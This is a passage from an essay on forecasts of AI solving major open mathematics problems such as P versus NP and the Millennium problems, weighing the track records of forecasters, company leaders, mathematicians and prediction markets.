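But the researchers' 29-year forecast was also for an easier target than any single problem that remains. They were asked about solving a problem of Millennium rank, so solving any one would count. If six problems each had an even chance of being solved within 12 years, independently and at a constant rate, there would be an even chance of at least one being solved within two years. The early solution of Navier–Stokes is therefore weaker evidence about P versus NP than it seems.

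### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts by different groups with 18 months of progress in AI generally. The mathematical examples in the table come from the LEAP panel.

| Group | Todd's verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Among the slowest | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026; they reached $100 billion by July |
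| General public | Among the slowest | FrontierMath score of 50% by 2030; it was 94% by September 2026 |
| AI experts | Too slow, but better | FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030 |
| Company leaders | Slightly too fast | Events expected in six months took six to 18 |

The verdict on superforecasters is consistent with the Forecasting Research Institute's review of 38 questions from its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters usually work on geopolitics, where it is often sensible to assume that little will change.

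Todd's comparison gives only a rough ranking, though, because the groups did not all answer the same questions, and company leaders choose what to predict and often leave the terms vague. The ranking also wouldn't have helped much with open problems, since experts, superforecasters and the public gave very similar chances that AI would help solve a Millennium problem. And most of the forecasters who expected slow progress correctly predicted that there would be no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

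In the week before OpenAI's new model solved Navier–Stokes, the company's staff could have given a better forecast than anyone else because they had information outsiders lacked. This advantage is largest for forecasts about the next few months, when an insider may be describing something that already partly works. It is much smaller for forecasts about 2035.

They also gain from being believed, because confident forecasts attract investors, customers and staff. This gives companies a motive to predict too much, but they sometimes predict too little. Taylor's collection includes a 2025 statement in which OpenAI expected "very small discoveries" from AI in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, yet its own model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. An insider's motive is therefore more a reason to look for specifics, such as a named problem and a date, than to discount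 the forecast by a fixed amount. Demis Hassabis's forecast about Navier–Stokes included both specifics.

### What "within a year" means from a company leader

Todd's rule is that anyone who took what leaders expected in six months and allowed six to 18 months would have done pretty well. This multiplies the stated time by one to three. A prediction of "within a year" made in December 2026 then becomes a range from December 2027 to December 2029. If every date in that range is equally likely, the chance that the predicted event has happened is 25% by June 2028 and 50% by December 2028.

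Hassabis's remark about Navier–Stokes fits the rule, since he expected 12 to 18 months and it took just under 20. According to Taylor, Schmidt said in 2025 that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would probably emerge "in the next one year". Applying the rule gives a date between 2026 and 2028, which looks reasonable, although Schmidt doesn't run an AI company and "world-class" is hard to judge.

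I wouldn't use the rule for much more than this. Todd chose it after seeing the outcomes, and tripling a deadline makes almost any claim look better. Taken literally, the rule also implies that nothing arrives before the date a leader gives, but OpenAI's discoveries did. And it doesn't help with predictions that never come true.

### How to judge a new prediction

1. **Wording.** Write down the event, the deadline and who decides. If the prediction is about a proof, say whether Lean is enough or a journal must publish it.
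2. **Problem class.** Find a list of similar problems that somebody drew up in advance, and see what share AI has solved. For one named problem, this is only a starting point.
3. **Checker.** Ask whether a program can recognise success. If people have to understand or admire the result, allow extra time.
4. **Cost of search.** Work out what the attempts would cost, including the failures, and who would pay.
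5. **Record.** Look for all of the author's earlier dated predictions on similar questions, and see how they scored.
6. **Evidence against.** Decide now what would lower the probability before the deadline. If nothing would, the prediction expresses an attitude more than a forecast.

The result should be a range of dates or a probability, and it will often be wider than the author's own.

### Ninety-nine per cent by the end of 2026

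In August 2026 the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that, by the end of the year, there would be at least a million proved conjectures and solved problems, and about 99% of current questions would be "completely solved". METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* quotes this as an extreme view.

He set a deadline and fixed the target by excluding new questions. But he didn't list the current questions, so nobody can calculate the 99%. The prediction of a million proofs is easier to test. He expected more than 1,000 proofs a month at the current pace, with faster growth to come. A steady 1,000 a month from August to December gives 5,000. To reach a million, monthly output would have to grow more than fivefold each month, to about 800,000 in December.

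There may not be enough conjectures to reach a million. Jenne and colleagues found roughly a hundred suitable ones a week in new preprints. At that rate, mathematicians would need about 190 years to supply a million, so most would have to be older, less important or written by machines.

The success rates are also too low. They are 9% on OpenAI's October list, about 20% on Epoch AI's open problems, and at most 63% on Jenne and colleagues' sample, counting every unchecked claim as correct. Lean could in principle check a million proofs, but fewer than half of OpenAI's October papers came with any Lean code.

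The cost depends on the kind of problem. A million attempts at minor conjectures would cost less than $2 million, at under two dollars each. A million solutions would cost between $1.1 billion and $11 billion at the $1,100 to $11,000 estimated for each October result.

With less than four weeks left, Naskręcki's forecast is going to miss by a very wide margin. He made it in the middle of the fastest year mathematics has ever had, and he still greatly overestimated the pace. He was right, though, that people would understand few of the solutions; Aaronson reported this in October.

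### P versus NP

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Gasarch, predicted on 3 December 2026 that he would not see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine", that P = NP or that P ≠ NP. He is confident that P ≠ NP, but proving it requires showing that every possible fast algorithm fails, including those nobody has thought of. In the blog's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he compares using language models for such a proof to cavemen working together to reach the moon.

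A reader named Patrick replied that AI may soon do hundreds of years' worth of research in months, so Fortnow must also believe that people would fail to solve the problem for hundreds of years. He compared the problem to the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. Proving the conjecture also seemed to require ruling out infinitely many arrangements, and people eventually did prove it. Patrick's reply is good if more research reliably produces the missing ideas, which Fortnow doubts.

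Fortnow admits that his record on AI mathematics is mixed at best. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), posted on 4 November, he says he failed to imagine that AI would be finding proofs itself within five years. He had given up predicting what it would prove next, but still thought P versus NP needed new techniques that AI wouldn't find on its own. The VP ≠ VNP proofs came out between his two posts and did not change his mind.

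Scott Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. The day before, he had asked whether it would come tomorrow or in a year and answered, "Who the hell knows?" He gave no deadline in either remark, so neither can be scored. He is 96% sure that P ≠ NP is true, up from 95% before the VP ≠ VNP proofs. Fortnow also thinks it is true, so they disagree only about when someone will prove it.

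Proofs that no fast method exists are the best class for comparison, and AI produced several in one week of November. One showed that the matrix multiplication exponent is above 2, which Aaronson had never expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. The same evening, OpenAI posted a proof that determines, up to slowly growing factors, the fewest steps a standard type of circuit needs to compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing.

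These results may still be a long way from the main problem. Gasarch mentions one known obstacle. If every computer had a black box that answered certain questions in one step, P would equal NP with some boxes but not with others, so no argument that works equally well with every box can settle the question. Aaronson thinks the VP ≠ VNP proofs avoid a different obstacle, called natural proofs, but he could not yet explain how they get around the algebraic version of the black-box obstacle.

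Manifold's market *Will AI resolve P vs NP by 2050?* requires AI to come up with a key part of the proof. The price was 33% in December 2025, according to a copy of the page, and 45% in May 2026. If the chance is the same every year, 45% implies about 2.5% a year, or 5% over the next two years. That looks too low after November, but the record isn't enough to tell how much higher it should be, and a forecast of almost zero seems no safer than a forecast that it will happen next month.

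A public proof may also come later than a private one. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports suspicions that AI companies have published only a fraction of their results. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the US National Security Agency's efforts to a secret regulatory regime. A company might well hide a practical algorithm showing that P = NP, because it would break most encryption, but would have much less reason to hide a proof that P ≠ NP.

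### Hodge, Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer, and the mass gap

Spektrum's *KI bezwingt die Mathematik* reported in September that many people were speculating about which of the great problems AI would solve next. Experts have been bad at predicting the order of AI's achievements. According to Alexander, the order in which researchers in the 2022 survey expected AI to reach the milestones had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

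The remaining problems differ in ways that a forecast should take into account:

- The Hodge conjecture says that certain features of shapes defined by polynomial equations always come from simpler shapes of the same kind inside them. A counterexample would settle it, so a search might succeed without new theory. But its Lean statement needs thousands of lines of definitions, and people would have to vet these first.
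- The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture links the number of independent fractional solutions of an elliptic curve to the behaviour of a related function at one point. It belongs to arithmetic geometry, which Tao thought the Riemann proof used heavily. That is a reason to raise the estimate a little, but nobody yet knows which of the proof's ideas carry over.
- The mass gap is the unsolved half of the Yang–Mills problem. OpenAI's October proof gives solvers a theory to start from, but says nothing about how hard the second half is.

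Most public forecasts bundle these problems with the rest of the Millennium list. One example is Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, a market on Clay's official announcement. In June 2026 the prices were:

| Prize awarded before | Price |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% |
| 2028 | 13% |
| 2029 | 33% |
| 2030 | 38% |
| 2035 | 58% |

Under Clay's two-year rule, a prize before 2028 needed a solution published before 2026. There was none, so the 13% forecast was much too high even in June, before the autumn's results. The 38% forecast for 2030 now depends mainly on how quickly journals and Clay deal with proofs that already exist.

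The market's rules also require a positive proof and generally exclude counterexamples, so a disproof of the Hodge conjecture would probably not count. Traders could disagree about a Navier–Stokes result showing that a flow breaks down, because some might call it a counterexample.

### Other forecasts still open

Hassabis said in 2025 that AI able to invent conjectures as good as the Riemann hypothesis was probably three to five years away. No checker can identify such a conjecture, and its importance may take decades to become clear. Todd's rule would widen his range to 2028–2040, and I would trust the later half more.

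Tamay Besiroglu's bet with Daniel Litt is easier to assess. It concerns number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, at a computing cost of at most $100,000 each. The Riemann proof makes that quality look achievable, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its computing cost was within that limit. In another bet recorded by Taylor, Michael Druggan wins $1,000 if Litt says at the end of 2030 that AI has produced interesting mathematics. In April 2026, Litt called one result "reasonably interesting".

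| Forecast | Deadline | What would count against it before then |
|---|---|---|
| Naskręcki: 99% of current questions solved | End of 2026 | Every list of open problems with a known success rate |
| Hassabis: AI invents a conjecture like Riemann's | 2028–2030 | No AI conjecture that mathematicians take up by 2028 |
| Besiroglu: *Annals*-quality papers for $100,000 | 2030 | The best results still cost millions, or need expert guidance |
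| Druggan: Litt finds AI mathematics interesting | End of 2030 | Litt changes his mind |
| Solflare: a Millennium Prize, 38% | Before 2030 | No journal publishes a solution by the end of 2027 |
| Manifold: AI resolves P versus NP, 45% | Before 2050 | Years of heavy spending without a partial result |
| Fortnow: no resolution of P versus NP | His lifetime | AI finds new techniques that avoid the known obstacles |
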